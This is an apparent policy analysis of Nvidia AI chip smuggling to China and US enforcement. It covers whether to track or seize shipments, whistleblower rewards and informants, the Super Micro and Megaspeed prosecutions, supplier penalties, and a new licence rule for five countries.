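The official totals do not show how many chips escaped seizure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* puts the chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at a value of at least $160 million, and the seizures at more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. The difference of $110 million is not an estimate of what reached China, because the larger figure includes failed attempts. That larger figure is close to the price of the 7,000 or so chips Hsu initially agreed to buy, while Fox puts his actual purchases at $60 million or more. Some of the goods agents detained also came from other sellers, including a retailer in Massachusetts.

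The clearest documented loss is the first shipment, which contained up to 480 chips. The exports to Canada probably add to that loss. In April, a member of Gong's group chat reported that workers had finished relabelling 60 units, apparently baseboards, but O'Neill does not say where these went.

In a Florida case against Hon Ning Ho and three others, prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s went to China between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Law enforcement disrupted two other attempts, one with ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers that contained H100s and one with 50 H200s.

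### The cost of letting a shipment run

Each shipment that investigators let through may lead them to the buyer, but it may also deliver the chips. A simple calculation helps to compare the two. Suppose that a shipment contains *N* chips and that investigators have a probability *r* of recovering them at the end. On average, following it costs (1 − *r*)*N* chips. Suppose also that following it has a probability *q* of revealing something that will keep *M* later chips out of China, and that investigators could not have learned this in another way. Measured only in chips, following is worthwhile if

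*qM* > (1 − *r*)*N*.

The shipment that BIS stopped in Atlanta had 32 baseboards, or about 256 chips. The rest of the order was 268 boards, or about 2,144 chips. Letting the first shipment go to Hong Kong with no hope of recovering it would have been worthwhile only if there was at least a 12% chance that what agents learned would stop the rest.

That bar is harder to clear than it may seem, because BIS had simpler ways to stop the rest of the order. It could have traced the serial numbers to Lenovo and asked the company to hold further deliveries to Hao Global. Following a shipment is useful only for what it adds to such steps. *M* is also easy to overestimate, because a buyer who loses one smuggler may find another.

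But the Atlanta detention shows that stopping a shipment does not necessarily stop a network. Hsu remained free to buy chips, and three months passed before agents found the New Jersey warehouse. If BIS makes a seizure visible, it needs to be ready to act against the people involved, or at least watch what they do next.

The case for following shipments tends to weaken as more get through. The first may reveal a new warehouse or broker, but the fifth may take the same route as the fourth and add little to what investigators know, while the number of diverted chips keeps growing.

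### Fast and Furious

The US gun-tracing operation "Fast and Furious" shows how badly following a shipment can go. From late 2009, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) in Phoenix watched suspected "straw buyers", people who buy guns for someone else, instead of arresting them. The agents hoped to identify the leaders of a network that supplied Mexican drug cartels.

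The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2012 that the suspects had bought about 2,000 guns for roughly $1.5 million. Agents seized only about 100 of them during the investigation. They often stopped watching after a buyer handed the guns over, so they could not follow the guns up the trafficking chain. In Operation Wide Receiver, an earlier ATF operation in Arizona, agents hid trackers in some guns, but the batteries did not last long.

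In December 2010 gunmen killed Brian Terry, a US Border Patrol agent, in Arizona. At the scene, investigators found two rifles that one of the ATF's suspects had bought eleven months earlier. In January 2011 prosecutors charged 20 people, most of them straw buyers. That year the Justice Department told its prosecutors in the border states that agents must stop guns they know are about to cross the border, even if this ruins an investigation.

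Much of this applies to chips. Investigators can keep postponing arrests they could already make because they want to reach the head of a network. They may also assume that a colleague or a foreign government will take over tracking the shipment. Congressional investigators later said that two of the suspected cartel associates whom the ATF hoped to identify were already FBI informants. BIS could make a similar mistake if it followed a broker for months without checking what the FBI knew.

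Losing a small shipment of chips is easier to justify than losing smuggled rifles. One rifle can be used to kill someone the same day, whereas eight chips add almost nothing to China's computing power, and the harm comes from many chips accumulating over time. Servers are also easier to follow than rifles in the boot of a car, because an eight-chip server can weigh more than 100 kg and usually travels by air with shipping papers.

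However, the loss of chips may be more permanent. Police in both countries eventually recovered hundreds of the guns, often at crime scenes, but a server in a Chinese data centre is unlikely to come back. The ATF also had much weaker legal grounds to act than agents who find H200s labelled as adapters and booked to Hong Kong. Buying many guns in Arizona was not a crime in itself, and prosecutors doubted that they could prove the buyers had lied.

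### Sabotage and the Farewell affair

A government could also let a shipment through after tampering with it. The usual precedent is the Farewell affair. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the part of the KGB that collected Western technology, began passing documents to French intelligence, which code-named him "Farewell". The roughly 4,000 documents he handed over showed what the Soviet Union had obtained and what it still wanted. France shared the material with the United States.

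Gus Weiss, who worked for the US National Security Council, later wrote that he had proposed that the CIA help supply products on the Soviet shopping list, modified to pass an initial test and fail later. By Weiss's account, President Reagan approved the plan, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline.

Historians do not dispute that Vetrov leaked the documents, and France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983. The evidence for the sabotage is much weaker, because it comes mostly from former American officials. *At the Abyss* (2004), a memoir by former Air Force secretary Thomas Reed, contains the most famous claim, that sabotaged software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. Nobody has produced independent proof. A former KGB official from the region remembered only a smaller explosion that year and blamed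 it on poor construction. Critics also doubt that Soviet pipelines used such software at the time.

There is no public evidence that the United States has sabotaged smuggled AI chips. BIS could not do so under its ordinary enforcement powers. Secret sabotage abroad would normally require a written finding by the president and notice to the congressional intelligence committees.

Altering the chips would also be risky. Smuggled servers pass through many hands, so altered chips could end up with an innocent company in Malaysia. If the operation became public, Nvidia's lawful customers would wonder whether their own chips were safe, and Beijing would have proof of the tampering it already suspects. A buyer who tested the chips would notice if they failed immediately, but if they failed after two years, the buyer would already have had much of the use of them. Investigators could avoid most of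 these problems by replacing the chips with dummies before a controlled delivery and arresting whoever collects them.

### Choosing between them

If agents can take the chips without the smugglers realising who has them, they should usually do so and follow the people and the money, as they did in New Jersey. If the goods are already in a warehouse that agents cannot enter, or the smugglers would see the seizure, investigators have to choose between stopping the shipment and following it.

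Stopping the shipment is better when:

- The next destination is Hong Kong or mainland China, or a country whose police have not agreed to seize the chips.
- The shipment is a large part of what the network is likely to move.
- Bank records, shipping papers or a witness could identify the buyer.
- The smugglers have found a tracker or have started to change their paperwork, so they may already know that someone is watching.
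- Agents have followed similar shipments before and would probably learn little from another.

Following it is better when:

- The chips still have to travel within the United States, or through a country that has agreed to a controlled delivery, and agents there are ready to seize them.
- The shipment is small or agents have replaced the chips, and the network is preparing much larger orders.
- The missing fact is one that only the delivery can reveal, such as who will collect the goods.
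- Agents have more than one way to keep track of the chips, for example a tracker and an employee at the warehouse.
- The officials in charge have decided in advance where they will stop the shipment, even if they have not identified the buyer by then.

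## How are sources recruited, and what do they cost?

Investigators can follow a tracker to a warehouse, but they usually need a source to explain who ordered the chips and whether the sellers knew the sale was illegal. That source may be an employee who reports the firm, a company that reports a rival or customer, an informant who stays in the network, or a defendant who wants a lighter sentence.

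### Employees who report

Employees of server builders, freight forwarders and data centres sometimes witness a diversion. Some report it because they think it is wrong, and others because they fear taking the blame or resent a manager. A report made out of resentment can still be true, but BIS has to check it against shipping records, emails or another witness.

US law protects these employees unevenly. Anyone who retaliates against a person for giving a law-enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime can go to prison for up to 10 years. But only prosecutors can bring that charge, and it does not help a dismissed employee recover lost wages. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets employees of publicly traded companies seek reinstatement and back pay if they were dismissed for reporting fraud, which includes only some export violations. Employees can also reveal trade secrets in confidence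 to a government official to report a suspected crime.

These laws do little for a warehouse worker in Malaysia. Malaysia's own whistleblower law protects people who report to Malaysian agencies, not to BIS.

*Issue Brief*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that in the 2021 fiscal year, three-quarters of whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first complained to their own company. An internal complaint can fail if a senior manager is involved in the wrongdoing. In the Super Micro case, members of the compliance team raised concerns about suspicious purchases, and a co-founder allegedly pressed them to speed up their review.

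### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025, and Representatives Kean and Johnson followed with a House version in December. According to IAPS, the bill had not advanced further by the end of 2025. If it is not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

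Under the bill, a person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million could receive 10 to 30% of the money. Foreigners could claim awards too, which matters because most export violations take place abroad. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, and the bill would forbid their employers to retaliate. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. If it was, BIS would have to open a formal investigation and keep the whistleblower informed.

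If the bill had been in force, an insider who exposed Applied Materials' unlicensed sales could have received an award of $25 million to $76 million, based on the $252 million penalty.

Penalties that now go to the Treasury would instead go into an "Export Compliance Accountability Fund", which would pay for the awards and for the staff who review the reports, so Congress would not have to provide new money. According to IAPS, annual civil and criminal export penalties since 2011 have ranged from $2.4 million to over $1 billion, with a median of $29 million. IAPS expects the fund to take a year or two to build up. The current text may keep criminal penalties out of the fund, so a case that BIS handed to prosecutors might add nothing to it.

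If BIS could spend the fund's money on enforcement in general, it would also have a financial reason to seek fines from rich companies even in weak cases. IAPS recommends restricting the money to awards and the programme's core work.

### The SEC's record

The bill copies a programme that Congress created for the SEC in 2010. One of the programme's largest early cases concerned Merrill Lynch, a brokerage that had used billions of dollars of its customers' money for its own trading. Insiders reported the misuse, and in 2016 the firm paid $415 million to settle. Two years later the SEC awarded three anonymous whistleblowers a combined $83 million, or 20% of the settlement.

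The SEC had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by June 2025, according to Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*. Each award is 10 to 30% of a penalty, so the tips contributed to penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. Nobody knows how much of the misconduct behind those penalties the SEC would have found without the tips. Grunewald describes the programme's effect on lawbreaking as understudied, but existing research suggests it has reduced fraud in financial reports and deterred insider trading.

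The SEC has received reports from more than 130 countries, so distance does not stop people from coming forward. But the SEC mostly regulates companies and financial firms that have money in the United States, while BIS would often be dealing with a shell company somewhere like Kuala Lumpur.

### False tips, slow payment and fines nobody can collect

Large rewards may encourage people to exaggerate. The SEC requires whistleblowers to swear that their information is true and bans those who file frivolous reports. Conspirators who staged a violation to claim the reward would lose money, for example by paying a $10 million fine to receive at most $3 million. An employee could profit by luring an employer into a violation, but Grunewald found no example of this in other successful programmes.

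The more likely problem is too many honest but weak reports. In mid-2025 a single BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. If BIS had to assess every tip within 60 days, it might neglect existing cases. IAPS replies that insiders provide better leads with more context, and that BIS's 2026 budget rose by 23%. Both points are reasonable, but a larger budget does not help until BIS has hired and trained the agents.

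Slow payment is harder to fix. The 60-day limit applies only to the first decision, and BIS pays nothing until it has collected a penalty. An insider who reported Applied Materials in 2022 would have waited more than three years for the penalty alone. In *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), the lawyer David Rybicki says most export investigations take years to develop. Regular updates would make the wait easier but would not replace the income of someone who had lost a job.

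The most serious objection is that BIS cannot collect fines from many smugglers. On the $120 million server order described earlier, the maximum civil fine would allow an award of up to $72 million. But if the seller is a front company from which BIS can collect at most $2 million, a whistleblower could receive at most $600,000, and would receive nothing if BIS collected nothing.

Grunewald accepts this limit but points out that many of the companies involved are large and have assets or customers in the United States. The bill would therefore work best for recruiting people at server builders, distributors and chip makers. A front company's bookkeeper, who probably knows more about the smuggling, would have less reason to risk informing.

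An alternative is to let private individuals sue violators and keep part of the penalty, as the False Claims Act allows for fraud against the government. Such suits accounted for about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered under that law in 2022. But they would not make it easier to collect from a foreign shell company. They are also legally less certain, since a federal judge in Florida ruled them unconstitutional in 2024 and the case went to appeal.

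Some people who report export violations can already claim an award from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Its programme covers money laundering and sanctions violations, which often accompany smuggling. But an award depends on action by the Treasury or Justice Department, so a civil penalty from BIS does not qualify. An employee who reports an unlicensed sale that involves no sanctioned party or money laundering would normally get no award.

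### Companies that report others

A company may report a competitor because it is losing orders to a firm that ignores the rules. It may also report a customer whose order it has refused. Since April 2023, if such a report has led to enforcement action against someone else, BIS has treated it as a mitigating factor in any later case against the company that made it, even an unrelated one. BIS revised its penalty guidelines in 2024 to reflect this policy.

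The credit works like insurance for a large exporter that makes thousands of sales and expects to get one wrong eventually. It offers little to a small reseller that sells a few servers a year, and it doesn't guarantee anyone immunity. A company that reports its own violation gets a separate and usually larger reduction. Bosch, which reported itself, paid half the value of its illegal sales, while Applied Materials paid twice the value of its illegal sales.

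A supplier that turns down a suspicious order may have better evidence than BIS. Authorities allege that three men tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, supposedly for customers in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for China. Gerut reports that a company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and that a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. Agents arrested the first of the three men in March 2026. The supplier in such a case has the buyer's name, emails and forged certificates. The EAR do not generally require it to pass them on, and a buyer who is only refused can try another supplier.

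A report about a rival is usually weaker, because competitors see only prices, lost bids and what customers tell them. BIS can still use the report to decide which records to request. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS withhold information from an investigation in response to public-records requests, which gives the reporting company some protection if the accused firm wants to know who complained. Reporting to BIS also carries less antitrust risk than agreeing with other suppliers to refuse to sell to a customer.

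### Informants inside the network

An informant keeps working with the smugglers and tells investigators what they are planning. One example is the employee who secretly helped agents in Operation Gatekeeper. Informants may want money or revenge, or hope to avoid charges. They can tell agents when the next shipment will leave, whereas a whistleblower usually describes past events.

Using an informant may involve the government in the crime, because an informant who refuses to relabel boxes or forward messages will soon attract suspicion. Justice Department rules therefore require FBI agents to get approval before an informant takes part in illegal activity, and prosecutors must also agree in the more serious cases. If the informant helps send chips to Hong Kong, investigators face the same choice as with a tracked shipment, except that their own source helped move the chips.

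Informants can also manipulate the agents who run them. The FBI used the Boston gangster James "Whitey" Bulger as an informant from the 1970s, while he was committing murders. His handler, John Connolly, later warned him of a coming indictment, and Bulger escaped arrest for 16 years. A chip broker could report competitors to BIS while protecting their own larger business. Agents can reduce this risk by checking the informant's reports against bank and shipping records and having a second official review the relationship.

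Intelligence agencies also recruit people in smuggling networks, as the CIA did with the Tinner family, Swiss engineers who supplied a nuclear black market. The agencies can protect a source's identity for longer because they do not normally need the person to testify. Without that testimony, however, prosecutors may never be able to use what the source tells the agency.

Foreign informants may need to leave their country. The United States can grant up to 200 special visas a year to people who provide critical information about crime, and their close relatives can come too. A warehouse manager in Malaysia may find a visa more attractive than an uncertain award, but it does not help relatives who cannot leave China.

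### Sources in China

Sources in China take by far the greatest risk. China's counter-espionage law, broadened in July 2023, covers state secrets as well as documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. It also applies when a foreign organisation that is not a spy agency buys such information or pays someone to obtain it. The law could plausibly apply to a logistics clerk who told BIS that a military institute had received smuggled servers, and prosecutors could use an award payment as evidence.

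Espionage normally carries at least 10 years in prison, and courts can impose life imprisonment or, in the most serious cases, death. Hong Kong, which many diverted chips pass through, set a maximum sentence of 20 years for espionage in its 2024 security law.

China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in the country from giving data stored there to a foreign law-enforcement agency without official approval. A Chinese distributor may therefore have to break Chinese law to prove to BIS where its servers are.

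Beijing recruits sources too. Since 2022 it has offered rewards of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) or more for the most valuable tips about threats to national security. China's counter-espionage law also allows lenient treatment for people who confess and help the authorities. An informant who comes under suspicion therefore has a strong reason to change sides, and BIS could receive false information for months without realizing.

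The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012 and imprisoned others. The CIA has secure communications and decades of experience with this work, and BIS has neither. BIS would do better to look for sources in Singapore, Malaysia and the United States, and leave any recruitment inside China to intelligence agencies. It should also tell potential whistleblowers plainly that a promise of anonymity cannot protect them if their phones are searched in China.

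### Defendants who cooperate

A defendant often knows more than any outside source because they helped commit the crime. Before making a deal, prosecutors usually meet with the defendant, who explains what they know under an agreement that limits how the government can use the statements. If the information is useful, the defendant pleads guilty and agrees to help.

Prosecutors do not normally promise a cooperating defendant a particular sentence. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, they can tell the judge that the defendant gave "substantial assistance", and the judge can then go below the recommended range. Courts often postpone sentencing until after the other defendants' trial so that the judge can consider the cooperating defendant's testimony. The delay gives the defendant a reason to keep cooperating, but the defendant may wait years to learn the sentence.

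Cooperating defendants are particularly useful when smugglers rely on private messages. In the failed 750-server order, one of the accused allegedly wrote, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence against us." A member of a group chat can unlock it for investigators, explain the nicknames and confirm who wrote each message.

Defendants who cooperate in return for a lighter sentence have an obvious reason to exaggerate other people's guilt. Prosecutors have to reveal the deal to the defence, whose lawyers will question the witness about it in front of the jury. The testimony is therefore most convincing when documents or recordings support it. Cooperation is less useful if everyone the witness could testify against is in China. The lighter sentence can also look unfair if the witness played a large part in the crime.

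### The Super Micro server case

The largest US prosecution over AI chip diversion concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. It now involves four people.

| Person | Alleged role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Super Micro co-founder who directed orders through a front buyer | Pleaded not guilty and awaits trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | General manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office who worked with Liaw and the brokers | Fugitive |
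| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker and "fixer" who prepared dummy servers | Pleaded guilty and awaits sentencing |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Chinese executive who financed purchases and coordinated shipments | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the original allegations. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly gave Super Micro false documents to get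 the orders approved.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They do not give a total for the whole period, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of what went to China.

The smugglers allegedly used thousands of dummy servers to fool Super Micro's own compliance team. The team audited Company-1's warehouse in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the real servers were already gone.

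Some of the same dummies were later used for a Commerce Department inspection. A surveillance recording from 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, allegedly shows Sun and another broker in the warehouse unpacking the dummies, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attaching stickers to the dummies and boxes, and packing everything up again. Sun also allegedly posed as an assistant from a law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

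The recording is much stronger evidence than the inspection. An inspector who counted boxes and compared serial numbers might have reported that everything was in order. The recording shows people preparing the deception, which helps prove that they knew the exports were illegal.

Agents arrested Liaw and Sun on 19 March 2026, and prosecutors charged them and Chang with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Together the three charges carry up to 30 years in prison. Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty at first, and the court released Liaw on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*. Liaw has left Super Micro's board.

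Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which they describe as a target of the deception. The company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

### Willy Sun's plea agreement

Sun changed his plea on 8 October 2026. He admitted four counts, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Three were the conspiracies prosecutors had charged in March, and the fourth, conspiring to obstruct justice, was new.

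EconoTimes describes a 12 November plea agreement that requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, had reported in October that the guilty plea was already part of a deal, so the two sides may have signed or filed the written terms later. Sun is under home detention in New York, and two of his accounts at Taishin Bank, in Taiwan, are frozen.

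Sun could be a valuable witness against Liaw. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used encrypted messages to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme. Sun may be able to explain those messages and identify who ordered the dummies. But his duty to testify if asked doesn't mean he has told prosecutors anything new. Liaw's lawyers could also argue that Sun, who appears on film with the hair dryer, is blaming someone more senior to reduce his own sentence.

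Liaw's trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026, but he is now due in court on 3 May 2027. Sun's sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, which would let the judge consider any testimony he gives in the spring.

### The Megaspeed allegations

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shao as a new defendant and alleges that he used his companies as a front to order servers for Megaspeed and customers in China. Some of those customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao faces the same three conspiracy charges that prosecutors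 brought against Liaw, Chang and Sun in March.

Oreskovic (2026) writes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that the indictment appears to mark the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. According to AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), the indictment describes Megaspeed as a firm that presents itself as a lawful cloud business while helping to divert Nvidia technology. Megaspeed is not a defendant. It has previously said that its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal investigation.

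The indictment also mentions an "Owner-1" whose description appears to match Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. It does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing.

According to the new charges, Liaw allegedly messaged Shao in July 2025, when Super Micro was starting to accept orders for a new allocation of servers, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" At eight chips per server, that would be about 2,000 chips. The message came a month after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. If the allegations are true, cutting off Megaspeed by name may not have stopped it from getting servers through Shao's companies.

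Prosecutors unsealed the charges less than four weeks after the date of Sun's agreement, but they have not said that he provided the evidence. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the investigation had lasted more than a year, so it began well before the plea. Investigators could have found the messages on a phone they seized when they arrested Liaw.

The case also shows the limits of relying on a supplier as a source. A week before the indictment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers the company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. He blamed smuggling on customers several steps removed from Nvidia. He also had a personal conflict of interest. By his own testimony, he had continued a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The indictment does not accuse him or Nvidia of taking part in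 the scheme, and Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that he broke the law.

With Shao and Chang out of reach, prosecutors may look for witnesses among Megaspeed's staff and suppliers outside China. The public charges could help, because people who handled the orders now know that the company is under criminal investigation and that the first to cooperate usually gets the best terms. Those who fear prosecution and don't trust prosecutors enough to cooperate may leave for China instead.

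## Should action fall on the smugglers, the supplier, the route or the chips?

Shao and Chang face criminal charges but have not appeared in court, because neither is in US custody. The United States can also pressure the companies that sell the servers or the countries that smugglers ship them through, or it can target the chips themselves.

| Target | Main tools | Works best against | Common way round it |
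|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers | Arrest, extradition | People who live in or visit cooperative countries | Staying in China |
| Supplier | Penalties, audits | Companies with American assets | Buying through resellers |
| Route | Licence requirements | Front companies in the countries covered | Moving to another country |
| Chips | Seizure, refusal of service, remote checks | Chips that are still outside China | Independent repair, older chips |

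### Smugglers

The Justice Department requests the extradition of a suspect abroad through diplomatic channels. A foreign court then decides whether the treaty covers the offence and whether there is enough evidence, and a minister usually makes the final decision. Most treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, which is a problem for export cases because many governments do not enforce American controls. Prosecutors can often meet this requirement by adding a fraud charge, since lying to a supplier to obtain goods is a crime almost everywhere.

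The United States has extradition treaties with Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Japan, but not with China, Taiwan or Indonesia. It suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. A country without a treaty can still hand someone over if its own law allows it.

Lim Yong Nam, a Singaporean businessman, was caught in this way. US prosecutors charged him in 2010 in connection with 6,000 radio modules bought from a Minnesota company. The buyers had said the modules were for a telecoms project in Singapore, but the modules went to Iran, and coalition forces later found some in unexploded bombs in Iraq. Singapore's High Court blocked Lim's extradition in 2012. Two years later, police arrested him when he travelled to Indonesia, which sent him to the United States in 2016, where a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison.

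An arrest may not lead to a trial. Huawei's Meng Wanzhou fought extradition from Canada for almost three years. She went home after agreeing to a statement of facts, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Charges can still hurt a suspect who never leaves China. Banks and shipping companies may refuse to deal with the suspect, and US prosecutors can seize dollars that pass through the United States. In 2014 prosecutors charged Li Fangwei, a Chinese broker accused of supplying Iran's missile programme, and seized more than $6.8 million from accounts that foreign banks held in the United States. The State Department offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest, but nobody has caught him.

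Arrests damage a smuggling network most when they remove someone with rare skills or contacts, such as a broker whom Super Micro's sales staff trust. The network can quickly replace people who relabel boxes.

### The supplier: reporting a violation

A server builder cannot move its factories and customers to China to avoid a fine, and it has records that show what its staff knew. BIS therefore encourages companies to report their own violations.

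A company that finds a possible violation can send BIS a short first notice and then has 180 days to submit a full account. BIS has historically closed most of these cases with no action or a warning letter. For serious cases, its guidelines set a starting point for the penalty, which officials adjust for factors such as cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance programme. On the $120 million server order described earlier, the starting points would be:

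| | Ordinary violation | Egregious violation |
|---|---|---|
| Company reported itself | Up to half the sale: $60 million | Up to half the legal maximum: $120 million |
| Company did not | Up to the value of the sale: $120 million | Up to the legal maximum: $240 million |

BIS can treat a company's deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as an aggravating factor. Suppose reporting would cost the company $60 million, while hiding the violation and being caught would cost $240 million. If the company cared only about the expected fine, it would report when the chance of being caught was above one in four. Whistleblowers and inspections raise that chance, which makes self-disclosure more attractive.

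Reporting a violation to BIS does not settle a possible criminal case. The Justice Department has its own self-disclosure policy, and a company that reports a wilful violation only to BIS may lose that policy's benefits.

A settlement can also control what the company does next. In 2023 Seagate, which makes hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million in instalments over five years for selling $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. BIS also required audits and imposed a suspended five-year denial of Seagate's export privileges, which it can bring into force if Seagate breaks the agreement.

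The case of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows how serious that threat is. In 2018, BIS activated a suspended denial order against ZTE because it had made false statements about disciplining its staff. ZTE had to halt its main operations within weeks, and regained its access only after paying another $1 billion and accepting outside compliance monitors.

BIS could hardly impose a full denial order on Nvidia, because it would also cut off the American companies and allies that the controls are meant to favour. Nvidia therefore has little reason to fear one. Fines, audits and limits on particular sales are more credible threats.

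### Cadence

The settlement with Cadence Design Systems, a chip-design software company, illustrates what investigators need in order to prove what a supplier knew. One of Cadence's customers was China's National University of Defense Technology, which the United States had put on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers believed to support nuclear-weapons research.

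Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept dealing with the university under another name, Central South CAD Center. In May 2015 the subsidiary's head of sales warned colleagues to use that name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance staff. The sales continued for years and brought in about $45 million.

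Cadence had not reported the violations itself, though it received some credit for cooperating. The combined cost of $140 million was about three times the value of the sales. Cadence also accepted three years of probation on the criminal charge and agreed to audit its export compliance.

The email about Chinese characters made this case much easier than most because it connected the false name to a listed customer and showed that a manager understood the risk. Under US law, a company can be criminally liable for what employees do as part of their job if they act at least partly for its benefit, even if headquarters has forbidden it. Cadence therefore could not escape liability just because some employees had deceived others.

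AI chip cases are often harder, because the chip maker may never deal with the final buyer. Each company between them may have seen one warning sign without knowing what the other companies saw. If a supplier's sales staff do not ask who the end customer is, investigators may find no email like Cadence's.

### The dispute over Nvidia's checks

In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he testified before the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China.

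Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). This defence has some merit. Nvidia had asked server builders to check on their customers, and it stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed the company. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case also suggest that smugglers have worked hard to deceive suppliers.

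The senators were more interested in what Nvidia had known, and when. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China.

Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed, which had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The date of those refusals could matter a lot, because a supplier can have "knowledge" under the EAR without proof of smuggling. If Megaspeed refused an inspection and Nvidia then sold it more chips, BIS could argue that Nvidia had ignored a red flag. If the refusals came after Nvidia had stopped selling, they would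 be weak evidence of what Nvidia knew at the time of the sales.

The hearing did not establish that Nvidia broke the law, and the senators did not direct all their criticism at the company. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senator Pete Ricketts also wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board.

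BIS can ask more of Nvidia before this dispute ends. It could make approval of future exports depend on Nvidia collecting the names of final buyers from its distributors and reporting any customer who refuses an inspection. BIS could later compare the reports with what happened to the chips. If Nvidia had ignored a warning, those records would make that easier to prove. The Keelung case, in which a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office allegedly vouched for a false order, suggests that someone outside the sales team should do the checking.

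### The five-country licence rule

BIS announced the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil on 16 November 2026. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

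The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change it.

Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that Chinese-owned buyers already needed a licence wherever they were. The rule therefore mostly affects buyers with no Chinese parent, including front companies with a local owner on paper.

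An unlicensed sale to such a front company is now a violation even if the supplier knew nothing of the company's plans. BIS also learns the buyer's name, the address and the number of chips before the chips ship. It can attach conditions to a license, such as regular inspections, and later check whether the chips are still there.

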